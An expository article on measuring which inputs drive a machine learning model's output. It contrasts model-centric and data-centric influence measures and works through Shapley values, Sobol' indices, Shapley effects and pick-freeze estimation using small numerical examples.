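# Model-centric and data-centric measures of which inputs drive a machine learning model's output

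## What influence means and what each kind of measure needs

A machine learning model takes a list of inputs, such as an applicant's age, income and number of past loans, and returns an output, such as an estimated risk of default. An influence measure gives each input a number for how much it drives that output. An applicant who is refused a loan might use these numbers to learn what counted against them. An auditor might use them to check whether race or sex played a part, and a biologist might use them to decide which of a thousand genes to test in the laboratory.

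The measures fall into two families. A model-centric measure analyzes the model's function, usually by evaluating it at inputs the analyst makes up. A data-centric measure uses records of observed cases, with their outcomes or the model's recorded predictions, so its result depends on how the inputs vary together in those cases. This division obscures the difference between what an analyst needs to compute a measure and what the measure describes, since a measure can require the model's function and still describe the data.

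"Data-centric" also commonly refers to methods that trace a model's output back to the training examples that shaped it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods, which score training examples rather than inputs.

### Models, records and a small example

The model is a function $f$ that turns $d$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_d$ into one number, the prediction $f(x)$. A record holds the input values of one observed case. It may also hold the model's prediction for that case or a label, which is usually the actual outcome, such as whether a loan applicant defaulted. Influence is local when it concerns a single prediction, such as a bank's refusal of one applicant, and global when it concerns a whole population of cases, such as which inputs the bank's model relies on most across all applicants.

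Take ten records with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a model that returns the value of $x_1$ unchanged.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Number of records | $f(x)=x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs are dependent, because $x_2$ equals 1 in half of all the records but in four of the five where $x_1$ equals 1. The prediction to explain is $f(1,1) = 1$. The average prediction over the ten records is 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5 to account for. Does $x_2$ account for any of it?

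Changing $x_2$ never changes $f$, so $x_2$ is an unused input and the natural answer is that it has no influence. If $x_1$ is the neighbourhood where an applicant lives and $x_2$ is the applicant's race, an auditor told only that race had no influence might feel misled. A lender who uses only neighbourhood can still reject most members of one race, a practice known as redlining. In *Variable importance and explainable AI*, Owen (2022) poses the same puzzle, with an unused input that nearly copies a used one, and remarks that "[a]ny choice we make is a feature and a bug."

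### Why influence is hard to define

Anyone with access to a model can change an input and see how the prediction changes. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, explain that the analyst must still decide which value to start from, which value to change it to, what happens to the other inputs in the meantime, and how to combine the many resulting differences into one number.

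They also point to a deeper problem, which is that the cause of an effect is harder to identify than the effect of a cause. One call to $f$ shows what the model would return if an applicant's income were higher. It is harder to say why the model refused that applicant, because several inputs might each have reversed the refusal. They compare this to a candidate who loses by 10,000 votes when ten issues each swung 11,000. Any one of those issues, considered alone, would look like the reason for the defeat. There are no known true attributions to score rival measures against, so competitions between algorithms, which have worked well for prediction, cannot settle which definition of influence is right.

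An input's influence is easy to measure when the inputs are independent and the model is additive, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$, because an analyst can judge each input's term alone, for instance by its variance across the population. When inputs interact, their effects can't be separated this way. Mase and colleagues use measles as an example. A person who has not been exposed to the virus has no chance of catching it, an exposed and immunised person has a 3% chance, and an exposed person without immunity has a 90% chance, a figure they made up. Whether exposure or immunity matters more depends on how many people are in each group. Exposure matters more if almost nobody has been exposed or immunised, while immunity matters more if almost everybody has been both.

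Dependence between inputs is a worse problem, because changing one input while holding the others fixed can produce a case that never occurs. Mase and colleagues give the examples of a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic and a person who left high school before being born. A model will still return a number for these synthetic inputs, but its training doesn't constrain that number. In the ten records above, all four combinations occur, though the mismatched pairs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are rare.

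An analyst who wants to respect dependence can use a conditional expectation. Choose a set $S$ of inputs whose values are known, and average the predictions over the cases that share those values:

$$E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S].$$

Here $X$ is a case drawn at random from the population and $x_S$ holds the known values. In the measles example, if $S$ contains only exposure and half of exposed people are immune, the average risk given exposure is $0.5\times0.03+0.5\times0.90=0.465$. If nine in ten are immune, as might happen where most exposed people are vaccinated nurses, the average falls to 0.117, even though the function is the same. The alternative is the interventional expectation, which fixes the inputs in $S$ and draws the others independently of them, so the immune share comes from the whole population rather than from exposed people.

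### The Shapley value

Either kind of average assigns a worth to a set of inputs. A sharing rule is needed to turn these worths into a number for each input. Lloyd Shapley proposed the most common one in 1953, in cooperative game theory, for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It requires a value function $v$ that gives the worth $v(S)$ of every possible team $S$, here a set of inputs.

Owen gives an example with three partners. Any one of them alone earns 4 million dollars. A and B together earn 9 million, A and C earn 10 million, B and C earn 11 million, and all three earn 15 million. Each partner's share is the average increase in earnings when that partner joins, taken over the six possible orders of joining one at a time. A adds 4 million when joining first (two orders), 5 million when joining after B alone, 6 million when joining after C alone, and 4 million when joining last (two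 orders). These six increases sum to 27 million, so A's share is 4.5 million. The same calculation gives B 5 million and C 5.5 million, and the three shares add up to the full 15 million.

For $d$ inputs in place of partners, with $N$ the set of all of them, the Shapley value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

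The bracket is what $j$ adds to a set $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. As Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, set out, this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the worth of knowing everything less the worth of knowing nothing.
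- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Shapley's own list (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*) had three axioms because its efficiency axiom also covered players who add nothing. Mase and colleagues find symmetry and the dummy axiom compelling. They consider additivity, the core of linearity, more debatable, but they adopt it too.

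For a local explanation, analysts usually let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when they know only the inputs in $S$. Then $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction and $v(N)$ is the prediction itself, so the Shapley values split the difference between the two among the inputs. For a global explanation, $v(S)$ can be the share of the output's variance that the inputs in $S$ explain, which Sobol' indices also measure. Computing Shapley values exactly requires $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ inputs. Eight inputs have 256 subsets and thirty have over a billion, so analysts estimate the Shapley values by sampling for models with many inputs.

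The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide a given $v$ among the inputs, but not how to choose $v$. The dummy axiom applies to inputs that add nothing to $v$, and these may differ from the inputs that $f$ never uses. So the axioms alone do not determine what share $x_2$ should get in the ten records.

### What the analyst has in hand

With full access, the analyst can evaluate $f$ at any input. Most of the popular measures assume this access, which is a strong assumption when a company keeps its model secret. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017) add in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* that the queries may be nonsensical. For example, the analyst might have to evaluate a classifier for medical records of men and women on records of pregnant men.

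Often the analyst has recorded predictions but cannot run the model. Mase and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using the scores for several thousand defendants without being able to run the algorithm on a new one. Of the eight methods they compared, only their own could work on such data. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) explain in *ExplainerPFN* that different models can make identical predictions on the records and still have different Shapley values, so the records do not determine the values of the model that produced them. In the small example, if the two mismatched records are removed, $f(x)=x_1$, $f(x)=x_2$ and $f(x)=x_1x_2$ return the same predictions on the remaining eight, so the analyst cannot tell which function produced them. Fonseca and Stoyanovich conclude that without access to the model the only coherent aim is an explanation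 "true to the data".

The full set of ten records contains every combination of inputs, so the recorded predictions determine $f$ completely. Any disagreement between measures over $x_2$ must then have a cause other than lack of access to $f$.

Analysts with the least access have labelled records but no model. Sliwinski and colleagues designed their measure for this case. It uses a dataset in which each record has one of two labels, and requires no assumptions about the algorithm behind the labels or how it behaves outside the dataset. What such a measure describes depends on the labels. For example, it describes a bank's behaviour if the labels are the bank's decisions, but borrowers' behaviour if the labels are actual defaults, which can be recorded without any model.

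### What the number describes

An influence number can describe the function, the function's behavior on a population, or the real outcome the function is meant to predict. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two users. A refused loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a different answer from this bank's model, so the explanation should describe how that model works. A cancer researcher who fits a model to gene activity and drug response wants to learn about the biology, and has little interest in that particular model because many others would fit equally well.

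Owen similarly lists several meanings of "important". An input may affect the outcome causally, it may affect the prediction mechanically, or leaving it out may worsen the fit. In practice, an input can be important in one of these senses but not another. For example, a model can rely heavily on an input that has no causal effect on the outcome, and Mase and colleagues want a measure that would reveal such reliance.

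*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the differences exact by defining when an input has no importance. An input is functionally irrelevant if some function $g$ of the other inputs equals $f$ everywhere, a definition that does not depend on the data. It is statistically irrelevant in the marginal sense if it is independent of the outcome $Y$, and in the conditional sense if it is independent of $Y$ given the other inputs. It is irrelevant to risk if the best achievable prediction error is no higher without it, and causally irrelevant if setting it by intervention does not change the distribution of $Y$.

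Even the two statistical senses can disagree when the inputs are independent. If two fair coins are tossed and $Y$ is 1 when they differ, either coin alone gives no information about $Y$, so each is marginally irrelevant. But once one coin is known, the other determines $Y$. Some notions coincide under strong conditions. For example, randomising an input, as in an experiment, makes marginal and causal irrelevance the same. Because the notions can differ, Raskutti and colleagues say that nobody should benchmark two methods against each other without knowing that both target the same notion. This rule is sound and quite relevant to comparisons between model-centric and data-centric measures.

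Replacing $Y$ with the model's prediction turns a statement about the world into one about the model on its population. For example, demographic parity is a fairness criterion that requires a protected attribute such as race to be marginally irrelevant to the prediction, meaning that the two are independent. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) also concerns the model's logic on the data it operates on, and rejects any explanation built with inputs from outside that distribution. *FADO* (2026) instead ranks inputs by the effect of manipulating them in the process that generates the data, regardless of how a predictive model uses them.

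An analyst with access to $f$ can describe the function, the population or, if labels are also available, the outcome. Without that access, the analyst cannot make claims about how $f$ behaves far from the records.

### Where the two families meet

The conditional Shapley value, which uses the conditional expectation of the prediction as $v(S)$, shows why access and object need separate names. Olsen and Christensen describe two ways to estimate that expectation. In the Monte Carlo approach, the analyst keeps the inputs in $S$ at their known values, draws the rest from their distribution given those values, calls $f$ on each completed input and averages the results. In the regression approach, the analyst uses least squares to fit a second model that predicts the recorded predictions from the inputs in $S$ alone. This second model estimates the same conditional expectation without new calls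 to $f$.

The same quantity can therefore be computed by a model-centric or a data-centric method. Both methods describe $f$ on its population, and both give different results if the dependence between inputs changes while $f$ stays the same. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), using a phrase from earlier work, says such values reflect dependence on "the information communicated by each feature" rather than algebraic dependence. An analyst who draws the unknown inputs independently of the known ones gets the interventional version instead. The software package *shapr* (2025) offers this as its fast "independence" option. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two value functions agree only when the inputs are independent, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*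 (2026) still describes the choice between them as unsettled.

In the ten records the whole choice comes down to a single number. Whichever expectation the analyst uses, $v(\varnothing)=0.5$, $v(\{1,2\})=1$, and $v(\{1\})=1$, because $x_1=1$ fixes the prediction. Only $v(\{2\})$, the expected prediction for someone who knows that $x_2=1$ and nothing else, remains open. Call it $c$. With two inputs there are two orders, and averaging over them gives

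$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(c-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=\frac{c-0.5}{2},\qquad \phi_1=\frac{1.5-c}{2}.$$

The two shares sum to 0.5 for any $c$, and $x_2$ gets nothing exactly when $c=0.5$.

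## Splitting a function's variance among its inputs, 1948 to 2017

The shares $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ describe one prediction. For a global measure, an analyst can instead calculate how much of the output's variance over the whole population comes from each input. Statisticians could do this for independent inputs decades before machine learning models became common. Engineers adopted the method for computer simulations, in a field called global sensitivity analysis. There, $f$ might be a program that predicts the strength of a metal from uncertain physical constants. The same mathematics applies when $f$ is a learned model.

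### Hoeffding's decomposition

Ronald Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie applied the analysis of variance to tables of experimental results in 1923. In 1948 Wassily Hoeffding generalised it to functions of independent random inputs, to study averages over small subsets of a sample. Mase and colleagues, who trace this history, give the rule behind every step, which is that a set of inputs gets no credit for what a smaller set within it already explains.

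Their measles example shows the steps, using the risks in the table below. Suppose half of the population is exposed, half is immune, and exposure and immunity are independent, so each of the four groups contains a quarter of the people.

The grand mean is the average risk over everyone, 0.2325. The main effect of exposure is the average risk among people with the same exposure, minus the grand mean. Exposed people have an average risk of 0.465, so their main effect is +0.2325, and for unexposed people it is −0.2325. The main effect of immunity, calculated the same way, is +0.2175 for people without it and −0.2175 for people with it. The interaction is what remains of each group's risk after subtracting the grand mean and both main effects.

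| Group | Risk | Grand mean | Exposure | Immunity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, not immune | 0.90 | 0.2325 | +0.2325 | +0.2175 | +0.2175 |
| Exposed, immune | 0.03 | 0.2325 | +0.2325 | −0.2175 | −0.2175 |
| Not exposed, not immune | 0 | 0.2325 | −0.2325 | +0.2175 | −0.2175 |
| Not exposed, immune | 0 | 0.2325 | −0.2325 | −0.2175 | +0.2175 |

With more inputs the procedure continues to interactions of three, four and so on. The effect of a set $S$ is

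$$f_S(x_S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]-\sum_{R\subsetneq S}f_R(x_R),$$

where the sum runs over all smaller sets $R$ inside $S$, including the empty set, whose effect is the grand mean. Adding up the effects of all $2^d$ sets gives back $f$ exactly.

Independence makes the variances of these effects add up too. When the inputs are independent, each effect averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, with the others held fixed. For a function of two inputs with grand mean $\mu$, the interaction is $f_{12}=f-\mu-f_1-f_2$. When we average it over $x_2$ for a fixed $x_1$, the first three terms cancel, because $f_1(x_1)$ is by definition $E[f\mid x_1]-\mu$. That leaves $-E[f_2(X_2)\mid x_1]$, which is zero only because the inputs are independent.

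Now take the effects of two different sets. At least one input belongs to one set and not to the other. Averaging the product of the two effects over that input gives zero, so the effects are uncorrelated, or orthogonal. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, derive the variance from there: square both sides of $f=\sum_S f_S$, subtract the squared grand mean, take expectations, and use the fact that every remaining effect has mean zero. The cross terms vanish and

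$$\sigma^2=\operatorname{var}(f(X))=\sum_{S\neq\varnothing}\sigma_S^2,\qquad \sigma_S^2=\operatorname{var}(f_S(X_S)).$$

In the measles population, the variance of the risk is 0.1487, which is the sum of three components: 0.0541 for exposure, 0.0473 for immunity and 0.0473 for their interaction.

### Closed and total Sobol' indices

Ilya Sobol', a Russian mathematician, turned these components into measures of importance in the early 1990s. The closed index of a set of inputs adds up every component that involves only inputs in the set. The total index adds up every component that involves at least one of them. As shares of the variance, with $-S$ for all the inputs outside $S$, they are

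$$C_S=\frac{\operatorname{var}(E[f(X)\mid X_S])}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subseteq S}\sigma_R^2,$$

$$T_S=\frac{E[\operatorname{var}(f(X)\mid X_{-S})]}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{R\cap S\neq\varnothing}\sigma_R^2=1-C_{-S}.$$

For a single input, the closed index is also called the first-order index. In the population above, exposure has a closed index of 0.36 and a total index of 0.68, and immunity has 0.32 and 0.64. The closed indices sum to less than 1 because they omit the interaction, while the total indices sum to more than 1 because both include it.

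Mazo (2024) explains in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* that the two indices serve different purposes. An analyst who can measure one uncertain input more precisely should pick the one with the largest closed index, since knowing it would reduce the output's variance most. To simplify the model, the analyst should look for inputs with total indices near zero, since these can be fixed at any value with little effect on the output.

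Both indices depend on the population as well as the function. In the table below, only the share of people who are exposed or immune changes. Exposure and immunity stay independent, and the risks stay the same.

| Exposed | Immune | Exposure alone | Immunity alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

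Even with independent inputs and full access to $f$, a Sobol' index describes how the function behaves on one population. An analyst who applies it to a different population can get the ranking of the inputs backwards.

### Running the model on pairs of inputs

The definition of the closed index contains an average within an average, which would be expensive to compute directly. Sobol' found a shortcut that needs only pairs of model runs. Draw two independent cases, $x$ and $z$. Build a synthetic input that keeps the values of $x$ for the inputs in $S$ and takes all the others from $z$, written $(x_S,z_{-S})$. Once $x_S$ is known, $f(x)$ and $f(x_S,z_{-S})$ are independent and both have mean $E[f\mid x_S]$, so the expected value of their product is the square of that mean. Averaging over $x_S$ gives

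$$\operatorname{var}(E[f(X)\mid X_S])=E\bigl[f(x)\,f(x_S,z_{-S})\bigr]-\mu^2.$$

To find the component for exposure in the half-and-half population, the analyst pairs people with the same exposure and independently drawn immunity. Half of the pairs are exposed and have an average product of $0.465^2$, and the rest have a product of zero. The result is $0.1081-0.0541=0.0541$ after rounding, which matches the component found earlier.

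Michiel Jansen's 1999 formula for the total index uses pairs that differ only in the inputs in $S$:

$$E[\operatorname{var}(f(X)\mid X_{-S})]=\tfrac12E\bigl[(f(x)-f(z_S,x_{-S}))^2\bigr].$$

It works because a distribution's variance is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws from it. Researchers call both methods pick-freeze because the analyst freezes some inputs and picks new values for the rest.

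The number of runs grows with the number of inputs, because each index needs its own synthetic inputs. For example, a budget of 1,000 runs for a model with 99 inputs leaves a sample of only ten for each first-order index (Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues, *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, 2026).

Pick-freeze assumes that $f$ has finite variance, that the analyst can run it at any input, and that the inputs are independent. If the inputs are dependent, the synthetic input $(x_S,z_{-S})$ no longer comes from the population and may be one of the impossible cases described earlier.

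### What goes wrong when inputs are dependent

In the ten records, $f(x)=x_1$ has variance 0.25. Knowing $x_1$ fixes the prediction, so $C_1=1$. The expected prediction given $x_2$ is either 0.8 or 0.2 and has variance 0.09, so $C_2=0.09/0.25=0.36$. Each closed index still lies between 0 and 1, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) notes, but the two add up to 1.36, so they can no longer be separate shares of one variance.

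Applied to these records, Hoeffding's formula gives $x_1$ a main effect of ±0.5 and $x_2$ a main effect of ±0.3. Since $f$ is just $x_1$, the formula also produces an interaction term that cancels the main effect of $x_2$, even though the model contains no interaction. The three variances sum to 0.43 instead of 0.25, and this surplus arises because the last two effects are perfectly negatively correlated.

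The total indices behave differently. Mazo defines them directly by the conditional variance, without Hoeffding's decomposition or any assumption about the inputs' distribution. Under this definition, a set of inputs has a total index of zero exactly when some function of the other inputs gives the same output with probability one. For the ten records, $T_2=0$, as one would hope for an unused input, but $T_1$ is only 0.64 because $x_2$ gives much of the information in $x_1$. If we remove the two mismatched records, $x_2$ becomes an exact copy of $x_1$ and both total indices fall to zero. Either input can then be ignored if the other is kept, but an analyst who ignores every input with a zero total index could discard everything the model uses.

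Later decompositions allow dependent inputs, but some require restrictive conditions on the input distribution and can give an input negative importance. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argue for using the Shapley value instead.

### Shapley effects

In 2014 Art Owen proposed defining the worth of a set of inputs as the variance it explains, $v(S)=\operatorname{var}(E[f(X)\mid X_S])$, and dividing the total variance among the inputs using the Shapley value. Owen's analysis covered independent inputs. In 2016 Eunhye Song, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum recommended the same measure for dependent inputs, under the name Shapley effects. They also proved that the shares are the same if the worth of $S$ is instead $E[\operatorname{var}(f(X)\mid X_{-S})]$, the numerator of the total index.

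Shapley effects sum to the variance of $f$, or to 1 if divided by that variance. They are never negative, because knowing one more input can't reduce the variance explained. Owen and Prieur emphasise that they also exist when some combinations of inputs are impossible, where other approaches fail. In their simplest example, the only possible inputs are $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. If a pick-freeze analysis fixes $x_1=1$, it can't vary $x_2$, which must be 0.

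In the ten records, $x_1$ adds 1 when it comes first and $1-0.36=0.64$ when it comes second. Its Shapley effect is the average, 0.82. $x_2$ adds 0.36 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 0.18.

When the inputs are independent, the Shapley effects follow a simple rule: the inputs in each interaction share its variance equally. To prove it, note that $v(S)$ is then the sum of $\sigma_R^2$ over all sets $R$ inside $S$. We can therefore treat $v$ as a sum of separate games, one for each $R$, in which a team earns $\sigma_R^2$ if it contains all of $R$ and nothing otherwise. An input outside $R$ never adds anything to that game, so the dummy axiom gives it zero. The inputs in $R$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each of them gets $\sigma_R^2/|R|$. Linearity lets us add up the games:

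$$\phi_j=\sum_{R\ni j}\frac{\sigma_R^2}{|R|}.$$

The main effect of $j$ counts in full toward $\phi_j$, so $\phi_j$ is at least as large as the closed index (before dividing by $\sigma^2$). It is no larger than the total index, which counts every interaction involving $j$ in full. Because an interaction has at least two members, at most half of it counts toward $\phi_j$, which lowers the upper limit to the midpoint of the closed and total indices. Mase and colleagues credit this tighter limit to Plischke and others. In the half-and-half population, exposure and immunity get 0.52 and 0.48, each exactly at its midpoint, because with two inputs the only interaction is a pair.

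*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) points out that for independent inputs, the Shapley effects are worth computing only if the closed and total indices that bound them are far apart.

When inputs are dependent, the total index can be the lower limit on the Shapley value and the closed index the upper. In the ten records, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.82, between a total index of 0.64 and a closed index of 1. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, explain this with a general formula. Any value function can be written as a sum of terms $m(R)$, one for each set $R$, and the Shapley value divides each term equally among the members of $R$, whether or not the inputs are independent. If they are independent, the terms are variances and so cannot be negative. In the ten records, the terms are 1 for $x_1$,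 0.36 for $x_2$ and −0.36 for the pair. The negative term removes the information that the two inputs duplicate, and half of it is subtracted from each input's share.

### What a Shapley effect leaves ambiguous

The unused input $x_2$ gets 18% of the variance. Owen and Prieur show the same effect for standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, where the unused input gets $\rho^2/2$ of the variance if $f(x)=x_1$. The two inputs in the ten records have a correlation of 0.6, for which this formula also gives $0.6^2/2 = 0.18$.

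Owen and Prieur accept this consequence. They consider $f(x)=10^6x_1+x_2$ where $x_1$ always equals $10^6x_2$, so $x_1$ has a much larger spread than $x_2$ as well as a much larger coefficient. The two inputs have equal Shapley effects, which Owen and Prieur find reasonable because $f$ can be written as a function of either input alone. Their argument is convincing if the aim is to find which inputs carry information about the output, but it does not help an auditor who wants to know which inputs the program reads.

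Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, list as a limitation that Shapley effects give credit to unused inputs, and add that they cannot distinguish interaction from dependence. Three small models, each with two fair-coin inputs coded 0 and 1, illustrate the problem. Within each model, the two inputs have equal indices.

| Model and inputs | Closed index | Total index | Shapley effect |
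|---|---|---|---|
| $f=x_1+x_2$, independent coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f=1$ if the coins differ, independent coins | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $f=x_1$, with $x_2$ an exact copy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

An analyst can use the closed and total indices to tell apart a sum, a pure interaction and a duplicated input, which the last column alone does not distinguish. This is a good reason to report all three measures.

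### Estimating the indices from existing records

The calculations on the ten records required no new runs of $f$. Grouping the recorded predictions by $x_2$ and averaging within each group was enough to find $C_2$. With a continuous input, no two records share exactly the same value, but neighbouring records have nearly equal values.

Gamboa and colleagues use this idea, first published in 2022, to estimate first-order indices. Sort the $n$ records by input $j$ and pair each output $y_i$ with the output $y_{i+}$ of the next record in the order, with the last record paired with the first. The estimate is

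$$\widehat C_j=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,y_{i+}-\bar y^2}{\frac1n\sum_i y_i^2-\bar y^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average output. The neighbour plays the part of the second run in pick-freeze: it has almost the same value of $x_j$, while its other inputs vary as they do in the population. One sample serves for all the inputs, since the analyst only has to sort it again for each one. A quantity designed for people who could run the model at will thus becomes a data-centric measure, and it uses no synthetic inputs.

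Gamboa and colleagues assume independent inputs and a function that varies smoothly with $x_j$. In *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis*, Chhaibi, Gamboa and Pellegrini (2026) prove under much weaker assumptions that the estimate converges to the true index. The function only has to be bounded, and the input only has to have a continuous distribution. They treat everything other than $x_j$ as independent noise, but note that any pair of an input and an output can be written in that form. The method therefore also works when the inputs depend on each other, although the closed indices may then sum to more than 1, as they did above.

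A set of inputs' share of the variance is harder to estimate when the set is larger. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening Using Nearest Neighbor*, pair each record with its nearest neighbours on all the inputs in the set. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of records, $n$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for one or two inputs, but only like $n^{-1/k}$ for a set of $k\geq3$. Halving the bound takes four times as many records for one input and 64 times as many for six, because near neighbours become scarcer as inputs are added. This is a serious obstacle for Shapley effects, which depend on sets of every size.

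Their $y$ can be an actual outcome instead of a model's prediction, so an analyst who reports a Sobol' index from records should state which column they used as $y$.

### Estimation in 2025 and 2026

Analysts who can run a model only a limited number of times often fit an emulator, a fast approximation to $f$, and compute the indices from that. Francom and Nachtsheim, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested this on a ten-input model of metal strength. Their reference values came from the Fourier Amplitude Sensitivity Test, an older way to compute Sobol' indices, with two million runs. An emulator built from 1,000 runs matched these values. The Fourier method was unreliable with 1,000 runs, and a pick-freeze routine had fairly large uncertainty with a similar number. The emulator was the most accurate option until the number of runs reached tens of thousands.

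The difference is large enough to make an emulator the sensible first choice for a computationally demanding model that is smooth and has independent inputs. However, the result comes from only one such model, and an emulator's errors carry over into the indices.

Shapley effects take more computation to estimate when the inputs are dependent. Hirono and Goda (2026) explain in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* that analysts can handle the large number of input sets by sampling random orders of the inputs. But each set also requires drawing some inputs from their distribution given the others, which can be difficult even when drawing all the inputs together is easy. For example, a simulation might first draw the parameters of a wind distribution and then draw a wind load from it. To fix the load and redraw the parameters, the analyst has to draw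 them from their distribution given that load.

Hirono and Goda make these draws with Markov chains, random walks that settle into the required distribution if they run long enough. Stopping a chain early normally biases the result. To remove the bias, they run a second copy of each chain one step behind, using the same random numbers, until the two meet. They then add a correction for the differences between the two chains before they met. They prove that, under stated conditions, the estimates of the Shapley effects (before division by the total variance) are unbiased and have finite variance. The method still requires a known input distribution and unrestricted access to $f$.

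Monteiro and colleagues work with far less: a sample of the inputs at which a system failed. The output here is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance of failure given $x_S$ is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid x_S)=p\,\frac{g_S(x_S)}{h_S(x_S)},$$

where $p$ is the overall chance of failure, $g_S$ is the density of the inputs in $S$ among failures and $h_S$ is their density in the whole population. If $p$ and the input distribution are known, an analyst can estimate $g_S$ from the failures alone and so find how much of the variance $S$ explains. Earlier methods relied on nearest neighbours and typically handled fewer than ten inputs. Monteiro and colleagues estimate the densities instead, with the aim of going beyond ten, and use the same failures to bound the estimation error.

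### From global shares back to single cases

A Shapley effect is also an average of local values, but not of the usual ones, which average to zero for every input. The usual local values take the worth of $S$ for a particular case to be its conditional expectation $E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. The average of this worth over the population is $\mu$ for every set, so each input's positive and negative local values cancel.

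Borgonovo and colleagues avoid the cancellation with a squared value function that Mase and others introduced in 2020:

$$v_x(S)=\bigl(E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]-\mu\bigr)^2.$$

Its average over the population is $\operatorname{var}(E[f(X)\mid X_S])$. Because the Shapley value is linear, the average of the local shares is the Shapley effect, whether or not the inputs are independent. In each of the ten records, the local shares happen to be 0.205 for $x_1$ and 0.045 for $x_2$, and dividing them by the variance of 0.25 gives 0.82 and 0.18. Because of the squaring, the local shares no longer show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

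Borgonovo and colleagues recommend looking at the local shares before averaging them, because an input may matter only in one part of the population. When a tenth of people in the measles example are exposed and a tenth are immune, exposure alone explains 90% of the variance in risk, and nine tenths of that contribution comes from the people who were exposed.

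## Querying a classifier or reading its records, 2010 to 2019

A share of variance describes a whole population, but someone refused a loan wants an explanation of one decision. From 2010, computer scientists developed measures of how inputs influence the individual predictions of classifiers, models that assign each case to a class, such as repaying or defaulting. The measures below that query the classifier give no credit to an input it does not use. Of those that use only records, some give such an input credit and others do not.

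### Hiding every set of inputs

A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, traces the use of Shapley values for single predictions to work in Ljubljana. There, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) set out to explain any classifier's prediction for any case in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Their opening example is an adult woman travelling third class on the Titanic. A classifier gives her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for the average passenger. Only her sex raises the prediction, while her class lowers it and her age lowers it slightly.

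That classifier is simple enough for an analyst to read each input's contribution from its equation. For other classifiers, two earlier methods varied one input at a time and measured how much the average prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show the flaw in this approach with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If either 1 is hidden, the other still guarantees that the result is 1. The methods therefore give both inputs zero influence, although nothing else determines the result.

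Their remedy is to hide every possible set of inputs. For a case $x$, the worth of knowing the set $S$ is

$$v(S)=E[f(x_S,U_{-S})]-E[f(U)],$$

where $U$ is a synthetic input drawn uniformly from all combinations of values. In the OR example, knowing either input raises the expected result from 3/4 to 1, and knowing both adds nothing more. So $v$ is 1/4 for each input alone and for the pair, and the Shapley value gives each input 1/8.

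Each input equals 1 in five of the ten records, so uniform draws happen to match the frequencies in the population. Someone who knows only that $x_2=1$ still expects a prediction of 0.5, because the draw for $x_1$ ignores $x_2$. So $c=0.5$, and the other 0.5 of the prediction $f(1,1)=1$ is attributed to $x_1$, with 0 for $x_2$.

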